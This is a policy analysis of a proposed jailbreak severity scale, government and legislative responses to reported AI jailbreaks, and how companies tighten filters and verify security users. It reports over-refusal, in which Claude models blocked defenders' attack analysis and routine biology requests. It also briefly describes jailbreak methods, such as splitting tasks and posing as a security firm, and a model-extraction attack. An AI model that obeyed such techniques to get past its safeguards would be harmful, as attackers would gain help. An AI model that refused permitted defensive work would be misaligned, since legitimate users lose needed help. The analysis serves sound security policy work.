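| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Ordinary tools or weaker models give the same result | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
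| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the known technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

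Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak can therefore give an expert hacker a great deal and still be very hard to operate. Capability gain depends on whether the answer helps an expert or only a beginner, and also on the answer's quality. If a model lists fifty supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker needs an expert to pick them out, so the capability gain is lower.

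The scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is a CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is a CJS-0 if it comes from ordinary tutorials.

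Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, and calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". On such a scale, adding the scores makes sense if each extra point on any axis multiplies the danger by the same factor, *k*. A jailbreak with scores *c*, *b*, *w* and *d* on the four axes is then *k*^(*c*+*b*+*w*+*d*) times as dangerous as one with the lowest scores, so a higher total means a more dangerous jailbreak. But this assumes that a point for being easy to find matters as much as a point for helping experts, a judgment the draft doesn't support with data on real attacks.

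A sum like this also can't represent a jailbreak that adds no danger, so Anthropic has a separate rule for that case. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.

The calculated level is a minimum. A scorer may raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has uncovered a critical new flaw in widely used software, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unresolved findings. Nobody may lower it, which prevents a developer from calculating the level and then arguing for a lower one.

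The rule offers no similar protection against overreaction. The draft does not name who decides on an increase, and the reason "no fix is likely soon" will apply to many jailbreaks when they are first reported. An alarmed official could accept every score in the calculation and still raise the level. This gap is odd in a scale that grew out of a dispute over a government's overreaction, though a developer writing rules for its own products could hardly have given itself the power to lower scores.

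### Log4Shell and the Amazon report

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a logging tool built into a vast number of Java programs. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool or model could, the capability gain and the severity would both have been high. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it, so the finding is scored CJS-0.

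A CJS level therefore needs a date beside it. The example is also easier to score than real cases will be, because Anthropic assumes that nobody else could find the flaw in 2021. Someone scoring a new jailbreak has to guess what criminals and foreign intelligence services can already do in private.

Amazon's report also scores CJS-0, based on Anthropic's published tests. Weaker models reproduced the results in those tests, so the capability gain is zero and scoring stops at that step.

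The safeguards still failed. In the post that introduced the scale, Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities it wants Fable 5's classifiers to block, and Amazon's researchers got the model to write exploit code. But much weaker models could also provide that code. This helps explain much of the quarrel in June, since officials could point to a real failure while Anthropic could point out that it gave attackers nothing new.

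The result would change if the government's unpublished tests showed that the same wording helped Fable 5 find difficult flaws that other models missed. The capability gain would then be above zero, and the other axes would count. Breadth would get some points because the researchers used the technique on several pieces of code. The evidence on ease of weaponization is mixed because rewording the request was simple, but turning the answers into working test scripts took several manual steps.

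Discoverability would have been at or near zero on 11 June, when a trusted partner had shared the technique only in private. Publicity after the shutdown made the technique widely known, so the government's response would have raised the jailbreak's score.

The disagreement in June was thus mostly about capability gain. With a shared scale, the two sides would have known which test results to compare, but this would not have settled the disagreement, because their results may have been different.

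### Who does the scoring

Developers currently grade the severity of the jailbreaks that people report to them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies often use unpublished criteria, which differ so much that one company's most serious finding may barely interest another. They also think developers have a motive to score jailbreaks low, because developers like to announce that their models withstood outside attacks, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. In Gleave's experience testing models for several developers, companies listen to findings but dispute their severity.

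Barton-Cooper and Gleave nevertheless support the CJS scale, because a published rubric lets other people check the grade. They want it detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply, and they want similar scales for other dangers, including biological weapons. They also propose allowing appeals to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would include these decisions, so repeatedly grading too low would do some damage to the company's reputation. Eventually, they want a clearinghouse outside the companies to do the grading.

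However, checking a severity grade requires access to the jailbreak, because measuring capability gain means running the same task on other models and comparing the answers. Katie Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert in a position to judge Amazon's paper. When a technique is kept secret to protect it from attackers, most outsiders can't tell whether the developer scored it fairly. An appeals expert or a clearinghouse could solve this by reviewing the details in confidence, which is a better reason to have one than general suspicion of companies.

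Resilient Cyber raises a similar objection to the scale's ownership, arguing that a framework AI companies maintain for their own models will struggle for credibility. The newsletter would prefer an established security body such as OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP already runs the AI Vulnerability Scoring System project, which covers data poisoning and misbehaving agents as well as jailbreaks. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project.

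The companies may have a different body in mind. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a plan modelled on FINRA, the private organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body could compare one company's grades with another's. Because it would still belong to the industry, much would depend on whether outsiders could appeal against its decisions.

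Having a government score jailbreaks would replace one bias with another. Officials are blamed much more for failing to prevent an attack than for imposing an unnecessary restriction, so they have reason to give high scores. In June, they also had existing disputes with the company involved. A scorer independent of both the government and the company would be better for researchers.

### A baseline that moves

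Capability gain depends on what else is available, so a jailbreak's score can fall even if nobody fixes the jailbreak. This is partly a strength, because a fixed score would keep restrictions in place long after they had stopped protecting anyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, notes that a hacking capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

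Deciding what belongs in the baseline is difficult. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called baselining an open question that might need common practice across the industry, and the CJS draft does not settle it. Anthropic counts scanners, public hacking tools and "comparable publicly deployed resources". An earlier summary of the same criteria, which Resilient Cyber reproduces, explicitly includes weaker AI models. But a rival's model may refuse a request in normal use and grant it once jailbroken, and the draft does not make clear which response the scorer should use for the comparison.

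The score depends heavily on whether jailbroken rival models count as alternatives an attacker already has. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI could break both Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in tests for under $300. If jailbroken rivals count, the capable model with the weakest safeguards sets the baseline for the whole industry. Each developer could then truthfully give its own jailbreaks a low score because attackers could use another model, and attackers would have many to choose from. If rivals count only with their safeguards intact, the score exaggerates what an attacker gains from one more jailbreak.

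The right baseline depends on the decision. An official considering shutting down one company's model should count jailbroken rivals, because the shutdown does little good if attackers can easily switch to another model. An official setting minimum safeguards for every developer should leave jailbroken rivals out, or the weakest safeguards will lower the standard for everyone. A single CJS level can't serve both purposes, so a scorer should at least list the models used for comparison and state whether anyone had jailbroken them.

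### Does publication make a jailbreak more severe?

Suppose two researchers find the same jailbreak, and one reports it confidentially while the other posts it on X. The model's answers are just as useful to an attacker either way, and the technique is just as broad and easy to use. But the jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if reported confidentially and full marks if posted publicly, which may be enough to lift it into a higher level that Anthropic regards as several times more serious.

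Scoring a jailbreak as more severe once it is public is reasonable as a measure of risk, because anyone can copy a posted prompt, while few attackers will repeat months of specialist work. If two jailbreaks are otherwise equal, a developer should fix the public one first. The zero-gain rule also protects people who publish harmless findings, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new stays at CJS-0 after publication.

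The axis becomes a penalty for publishing once a fixed consequence depends on the total score. If a government restricted models at CJS-3, publishing a jailbreak could raise its score enough to cause a shutdown instead of a filter update, and the researcher would probably get the blame. The scale also counts only how publication helps attackers, not how it helps the users, rival developers and defenders who learn of the problem from the same post. In its discussion of ordinary software flaws, Anthropic itself cites the security profession's view that responsible public disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. A severity score can leave out those benefits, but anyone using it to judge whether a researcher behaved responsibly needs to consider them.

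A developer can also improve its score through secrecy. Anthropic gives zero to a technique that is hard to find "and/or" kept confidential by a trusted reporter. Read literally, that could cover an easy technique whose finder has promised to keep quiet. But Anthropic gives the maximum score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, so the same jailbreak seems to qualify for both scores. The higher score makes more sense, because some of FAR.AI's working jailbreaks used public building blocks that other people could combine even if one finder kept quiet.

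Researchers whose private reports go unanswered have an incentive to publish, because publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity score and improve the chance that it gets fixed. The axis may therefore discourage publication by people who fear a crackdown and encourage it among people who want a slow company's attention. Nobody has yet measured either effect.

One remedy could be to score what a jailbreak does separately from how publicly available it is, much as CVSS does for software flaws. The CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, and optional metrics adjust for circumstances such as whether working attack code is circulating. Developers would use both jailbreak scores to decide how quickly to respond. Officials considering a lasting restriction would look mainly at the first, so a researcher's decision to publish would affect the urgency of the response more than its harshness.

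### Towards a common standard

Governments have had some part in this work. Politico reported in June 2026 that the White House and Anthropic were working on a shared way to assess jailbreaks. Anthropic says feedback from the government and its industry partners has helped with the draft. The founding members of OWASP's scoring project include people from NIST, the NSA and CISA, as well as from Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic.

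In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks, the widest industry effort so far. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that it covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, all of which have close counterparts in Anthropic's draft. The Forum is a natural place for a common scale because its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). Warnings passed between companies are more useful if the companies rate severity on the same scale.

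No US agency appears to have committed to using either scale. Resilient Cyber warns that every company and regulator could end up with its own, as happened with software flaws before CVSS. It also argues that the four axes leave out where a model is deployed. The same jailbreak matters far more in a model that can operate a company's computer systems on its own than in a customer service chatbot. This criticism is fair if businesses use the scale to protect their own systems, but weaker if a developer or government uses it to make decisions about a model as a whole, since they have to consider every setting in which people use it.

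Anthropic's draft does not attach a response to any level, which is the bigger omission for anyone hoping to prevent disproportionate crackdowns. Anthropic and the Commerce Department could agree that a finding was a CJS-2 and still disagree about whether it called for a new filter or an export ban. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, includes such a link, but for models rather than jailbreaks. NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs.

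## How often governments act on reported jailbreaks

The June 2026 order against Anthropic appears to be the only time a government has restricted a leading AI model and publicly given a reported jailbreak as the reason. Governments have heard about many other jailbreaks without restricting the models. They have also banned AI products for other reasons, such as data protection, sometimes in the same weeks that researchers published jailbreaks of them.

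| Case | Who reported it | Publicly? | What governments did | Was the report the stated reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, early 2025 | Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, among others | Yes | Several barred DeepSeek from official devices | No, they mostly cited data and security |
| Claude's safeguards, 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | Privately, then in a summary by Anthropic | No known restriction | No restriction to explain |
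| Claude Code, November 2025 | Anthropic, after hackers had used the jailbreak | Yes | A US House committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify | Yes, for the hearing |
| Grok, January 2026 | Users and journalists | Yes | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it temporarily | No, they cited sexual images of real people |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | UK AISI | Yes | No known restriction | No restriction to explain |
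| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon | No | The US imposed export controls | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | UK AISI | Yes | Release was on hold during talks with US officials, with no known withdrawal later | Officials named no jailbreak report |

These are prominent cases rather than a sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often governments act. Far more jailbreaks have led to no restriction than are counted here. Some restrictions may also be missing, because Commerce sends "is informed" letters in confidence. In its June letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo asked whether other developers had received one.

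The British cases are weaker evidence of restraint than they look, because UK AISI tests models but cannot itself take them off the market. The 2025 tests of Claude are a better comparison because they involved the same company and US testing body as the Fable 5 dispute. CAISI and UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, which the US government treated as an engineering problem. The two agencies told Anthropic, which rebuilt part of its safeguards and later published an account of the work.

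The US government also responded mildly to an actual attack. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, in attempted break-ins at about thirty organisations. The hackers got past the safeguards by splitting the job into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security company. Congress asked questions, but nobody restricted the model. Seven months later, a demonstration on known and planted flaws led to a worldwide shutdown.

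In between, the models had become much better at hacking and officials more worried. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in Washington's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. In July, an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office mentioned White House clampdowns on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models over possible security risks. So the many jailbreaks that governments ignored before April 2026 may be a poor guide to how they will respond to the next one.

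Governments can also act quickly when no researcher has reported anything. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok within days of an international outcry over sexualised images of real people that users were making with it. The victims were visible, and the safeguards were so weak that most users could get the images just by asking, without a jailbreak.

### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model that anyone could download. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated jailbreaking method to try 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard test set, and all 50 worked. Within about two weeks of that result, Taiwan, Australia, several South Korean ministries and the state of Texas had barred DeepSeek from official devices or networks.

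The governments' stated reasons for acting against DeepSeek concerned data security, although the dates alone suggest a crackdown on an easily jailbroken model. Taiwan's digital ministry warned about information leaking across borders. Australia's Home Affairs department cited the amount of data DeepSeek collected and the possibility that a foreign government could demand it. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, announced the state's ban as a defence against Chinese data harvesting. Italy's data protection authority had ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January, the day before Cisco published its results.

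The bans also make little sense as a response to jailbreaks. Keeping an app off civil servants' phones protects the documents they might paste into it. It doesn't stop a criminal from getting help with malware, because the criminal can use the app at home or download the model. A government worried mainly about jailbreaks would have tried to limit public access, but Australia, for one, left ordinary citizens free to use DeepSeek.

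The jailbreak results may still have helped give DeepSeek a reputation as unsafe, which would have made a ban easier to announce. Later tests supported that reputation. In September 2025, CAISI reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models tested. But this report came months after the device bans, which would probably have happened without any jailbreak research.

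### When export rules reach the researcher

The Fable 5 order restricted a product. Export controls can also restrict with whom researchers may share their knowledge, as computer security specialists learned in 2013.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries, including the United States and most of Europe, on which weapons and sensitive technologies to control. Each country writes the list into its own law. In December 2013, the members added controls aimed at companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside.

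The members put export controls on the systems used to create, deliver and command intrusion software, and on the "technology" for developing it. In export law, technology includes technical information, such as an explanation of how to build something. The members did not control intrusion software itself, because that would have made every infected laptop an illegal export.

A thorough report of a software flaw often contains technology for developing intrusion software. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's program. To show that the flaw is real, the researcher writes code that gets past the computer's protections and makes the program run outside instructions, then explains how the code works. The code fits the definition of intrusion software, and the explanation is technology for developing it. Under the 2013 wording, the researcher could need a licence to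 email the explanation to the German company or, under the rule on deemed exports, to discuss it with a foreign colleague at the next desk.

Published information was exempt, as it usually is under export law. The controls therefore restricted a private report to a foreign developer more than a public post that attackers could read, which was the opposite of what people concerned with security would have wanted.

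Katie Moussouris, who served on the US expert group that renegotiated the text, writes for Luta Security that the wording also accidentally covered incident response and coordinated defence, and threatened "catastrophic delays for defenders". The Commerce Department proposed a US version in May 2015 and withdrew it for reconsideration after hundreds of critical comments. Other members had already put the controls into force. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard pulled out of running a phone-hacking contest in Japan, saying it was too complicated to get the licences in time.

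In December 2017, the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. Disclosure here means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. A US researcher may send working details to a foreign developer or to a coordination centre without applying for a licence. The definition does not cover sending them to a colleague abroad who has no part in the repair, or to a buyer who wants to use the flaw. The United States did not bring its own version of the controls into force until March 2022, with these exemptions and a further licence exception for many security exports.

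A jailbreak prompt alone probably isn't intrusion software. The Wassenaar text covers protections that make code run safely, such as isolating a program from the rest of the machine, and a safety classifier does a different job. But exploit code that a jailbroken model writes can be intrusion software, just as human-written code can. A tester who reports the jailbreak to a foreign developer with that code attached may therefore need the disclosure exemption. It is unclear whether the exemption applies, because the developer will fix a flaw in the model's safeguards, while the exploit targets someone else's software.

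The Fable 5 order also affected researchers, but in a different way. It cut off every foreign tester's access to the model, with no exemption for people checking the safeguards. Wassenaar's members took four years to write their exemptions, but a government can issue an emergency order in an afternoon, so an exemption for testing and disclosure has to be ready beforehand to help anyone.

### What governs US action now

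President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable 5 order. It asks developers to cooperate but does not let officials block a model because of a jailbreak. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* explains that developers may give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order states that it is not intended to create mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

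Commerce then found the power in export law instead. Jeffrey Kessler later warned developers that avoided the voluntary review, which made it seem less voluntary. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill that would require government approval for each release is "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". They also report that a White House task force on AI, the SI Force, has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

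The June executive order also created a vulnerability clearinghouse under the Treasury. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, decide which to repair first and distribute the patches. That description covers flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, but Axios expected the clearinghouse to sort reports about jailbreaks too, which are flaws in the AI's own safeguards.

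A clearinghouse could warn several developers at once, and its staff could learn to recognise trivial findings before they alarmed anyone senior. But the Treasury secretary was also the official Amazon's chief executive told about the Fable 5 jailbreak. Unless the government separates the people who sort reports from those who impose restrictions, researchers have reason to wonder whether a report will lead to a fix or a shutdown.

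It is also unclear how good a developer's safeguards have to be. *Wired* reported in June 2026 that the White House wanted Anthropic to block jailbreaks entirely. Every model can be jailbroken, so such a rule would let the government block any model it chose, and in practice officials would pick targets on other grounds. Anthropic said of the order itself that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes the statement.

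Commerce eventually accepted a classifier that still missed a small share of attempts at one technique. The demand for complete resistance may have been an opening position, or a misunderstanding that technical staff later corrected. Officials have not published the standard that replaced it, so developers preparing their next release still have to guess what would satisfy the government. The Cato Institute describes the episode as closer to "an informal, ad hoc evaluation process".

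### What the bills in Congress would change

By early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on leading AI models, but none had become law. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in how serious a jailbreak finding must be to justify a block, who has to prove it, and how a developer can challenge the block.

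**FRONTIER**, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, has the most detailed emergency procedure. The July version, which Trahan has since revised, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, and the kind most relevant to jailbreaks is the model giving help that is "not otherwise publicly available" with a cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

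A reported jailbreak could meet this test, but Amazon's probably would not have if Anthropic is right that weaker public models gave the same help. The bill's condition about public availability serves the same purpose as capability gain in Anthropic's severity scale, and both leave unclear whether help from a jailbroken rival counts.

The secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would get a copy. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, with the burden of proof on the secretary, and then go to the federal courts in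 Washington. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

This is much better than a letter with no details that arrives at 5:21 on a Friday, but it has two weaknesses. First, Commerce kept the Fable 5 controls in place for 18 days, and an equally hasty provisional order could shut a model down for more than twice as long before anyone had to make a final finding. Second, an official in a hurry would decide whether there was time for notice. The July text makes this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the June order relied on the risk of military-intelligence use abroad, and Commerce might argue that this is a separate ground and that it can still use its export powers.

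Outside verifiers could also start the process. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. Under the bill, a developer's precautions would pass if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so some jailbreaks could go unfixed. A jailbreak alone isn't on the bill's list of critical safety incidents, though large developers would have to report any catastrophic risk it revealed. The revised bill keeps a power to block models and, unlike the July version, leaves stronger state laws in place.

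The MONITOR bill, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to the Targeted News Service, would require testing by independent organisations and approval before a developer could release an advanced model. A jailbreak would therefore matter most before release, when a tester's finding could become a reason to refuse approval. Refusing approval is less disruptive than withdrawing a product people already depend on. But the developer would have to satisfy the regulator before it could sell the model, so a vague standard would do more harm here than in an emergency power that officials rarely use. The approval rule would need a threshold for how serious a jailbreak must be to block release.

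**SAFE AI**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The commerce secretary could block a model that failed federal safety standards or seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also create an emergency power to stop a model that poses what Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement promises due process but does not describe a hearing or an appeal.

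A jailbreak that enabled a serious attack could presumably meet that description. Hashim and colleagues point out that the secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, while most of the bill would take 18 months to come into effect, which they consider too slow given how fast AI is advancing. The gap is also a problem for developers and testers, because for a year and a half the secretary could halt a model over a jailbreak when no standards yet defined an acceptable model.

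The bills mostly concern the developer's rights. A developer's appeal would not give the researcher whose report started the process a right to be heard or protection from blame for the result. Separate proposals to protect researchers deal with that problem.

### Acting before the facts are in

An official who hears about an alarming jailbreak usually has to decide whether to act before anyone has tested it properly. The case for acting at once is that officials can reverse a shutdown but often can't undo a successful attack. The developer also knows more about the model than the official does and has money at stake in keeping it online, and Jacobs makes the general point that "No industry gets to police itself".

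A rough calculation helps show when this argument works. Shutting a model down while testers check a jailbreak is worthwhile if the chance that the shutdown prevents a major attack, multiplied by the harm from that attack, is greater than the cost of the shutdown. With a 1% chance of preventing a $1 billion attack, the expected benefit is $10 million, or five cents for each of 200 million users. Most people who use a model for work would lose more than that in a morning. With a 1% chance of preventing a biological attack that does $1 trillion of damage, the expected benefit is $10 billion, which is probably more than a short shutdown would cost.

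Officials should therefore be more willing to act on a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons than on one that finds ordinary software flaws. *p* includes only attacks the shutdown would stop, so if other models give the same help, *p* is close to zero. Checking whether they do is quick when the developer and the government both have the report.

The harm from a shutdown, *C*, is easy to underestimate. It includes the security work that defenders can't do while the model is offline and the lessons that developers and researchers draw from the shutdown. Stamos told Axios that the June order had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". If developers respond by removing useful abilities, or testers by keeping quiet, the public is harmed long after the model returns. Bullock argues that using improvised powers without due process is a serious problem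 even if the Fable 5 decision was right.

Few people in this debate oppose all government power to block AI releases. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process could, however, be too demanding for officials to use in time, and critics doubt how committed Anthropic is to letting the government block releases. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that a draft bill the company circulated in the autumn was weaker than FRONTIER and arguably made it harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market.

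A short first order would meet most of both sides' concerns. The official could act the same day but would have to give a written reason, and the developer and at least one outside expert would see the evidence. The order would lapse within a week or two unless tests confirmed the danger. FRONTIER's provisional order is already similar, but it lasts 45 days, much longer than it takes to find out whether other models can do the same thing. If the tests showed a large new danger and no fix was ready, the government could keep the model offline with far better grounds than it had on 12 June.

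## How companies respond: stricter filters, narrower access and account bans

A company can restrict its own model without holding a hearing or publishing a finding. It can tighten a filter or close an account in an afternoon, often without explaining why. Some of these measures respond to a particular reported jailbreak, but most target misuse in general and affect researchers as well.

### The safety margin

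A safety classifier in effect scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the developer picks the cutoff score at which blocking starts. A lower cutoff catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent requests. A developer that sets the cutoff low deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and these requests make up the safety margin.

For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four groups. It tries to block every request in the worst group, which includes writing ransomware. The second group includes bug bounty work, writing exploits and penetration testing (breaking into a system to check its defences). Anthropic blocks these requests too, until it has better ways to limit such work to people it trusts. The third group includes searches for flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but blocks "a large fraction" as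 a safety margin. The fourth group includes debugging and reading security logs. Anthropic wants to allow these requests and regards any block as a false alarm.

The filter therefore blocks much of the ordinary work of people who look for flaws, even when it works as intended. Widening the margin blocks more of this work. For example, suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. After a jailbreak report, the developer lowers the cutoff, and the classifier then catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 3% of harmless ones.

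| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 990 | +40 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 | −40 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 29,970 | +19,980 |
| Harmful share of all blocked requests | 8.7% | 3.2% | −5.5 points |

The developer blocks about 500 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stops. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a small rise in the false-alarm rate affects many people. The change is worthwhile if letting one harmful request through does more than 500 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. That is easy to believe for help with a biological weapon, but much harder for a script that any weaker model would write.

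Blocking a harmless request is less disruptive if the user still gets an answer, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model. Actual false-alarm rates can also be far lower than these, as Anthropic's was before Fable 5.

But an average rate doesn't show which users get blocked. If security workers send 5% of the harmless requests in the example and all the extra false alarms fall on them, the classifier blocks another 40% of those requests.

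The detection rate also overstates the protection, because attackers can try again. If each reworded request has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. At 1% per attempt, the chance falls to 18%. Real attempts aren't independent, but persistence clearly helps, so developers also watch for accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter, which researchers also do when testing it.

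Defenders have run into these filters during real attacks. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that its author asked Claude Code in May 2026 to explain part of a worm that was hunting for Claude Code's own files. The tool refused and pointed to Anthropic's usage policy and a programme for verified security professionals. *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a similar case at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. After an internal OpenAI model broke into the company's systems, Claude models refused many requests to analyse the attack, apparently mistaking the analysis for an attack. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines and used it to reconstruct about 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

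In its July list for Fable 5, Anthropic classifies log analysis and malware reverse engineering as harmless. Yet in an October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, so researchers can't rely on the published categories to predict what the model will do.

Developers can also reduce the number of harmless requests their filters block. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests suggested that the model could give a weapons maker help available nowhere else. In August, Anthropic reported that it had cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Its staff had rewritten the classifier's training rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. A better classifier can reduce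 false alarms without simply letting more dangerous requests through. But the change took about two months, and professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

Anthropic set the original biology margin based on its own assessment before launch, not in response to an outside researcher. But it retrained its hacking classifier in June to block the technique in Amazon's report.

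### A feature withdrawn after an attack

Companies sometimes remove a feature when researchers show how to abuse it. In a well-documented case from 2024, the abuse was stealing part of a model rather than jailbreaking it.

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. Some companies let customers see the highest probabilities and raise or lower the underlying score of any token. In March 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could combine these two features to work out the model's full set of scores and, after enough queries, calculate the numbers in its final layer. This cost less than $20 for two older OpenAI models.

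The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and got OpenAI's approval before extracting its models' final layers. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. OpenAI restricted the combination of features the attack needed, a much narrower response than withdrawing a model.

Honest researchers still lost something useful, because token probabilities help a tester see how close a model came to giving a different answer, which the text alone doesn't reveal. Longpre and colleagues write that rigorous testing often requires this kind of detailed output. The attack threatened the company's trade secrets more than the public, so the company had a commercial reason to act that it wouldn't have with most jailbreaks.

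### Identity checks for security work

Stricter filters create demand for exceptions, and companies have begun granting them to users who verify their identity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced such a programme in February and acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had "historically created friction for good-faith work". By April, the first participants ranged from open-source security teams to large enterprises, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

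Anthropic's version has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page describes in detail.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, building exploits and other attack tools | Organisations only, up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids and payment networks | Organisations only, up to 25 users |

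An individual applying for Anthropic's Defense Access programme needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and a rejected applicant can try again after a week. The process is a modest burden for an established professional. Bug bounty hunters can use the programme for independent work.

Individuals can't get the tier that covers building exploits, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without industry accreditation can apply for it, but needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with offensive security certificates, and proof of recent work. Large firms can meet such conditions easily, but students and self-employed researchers often can't.

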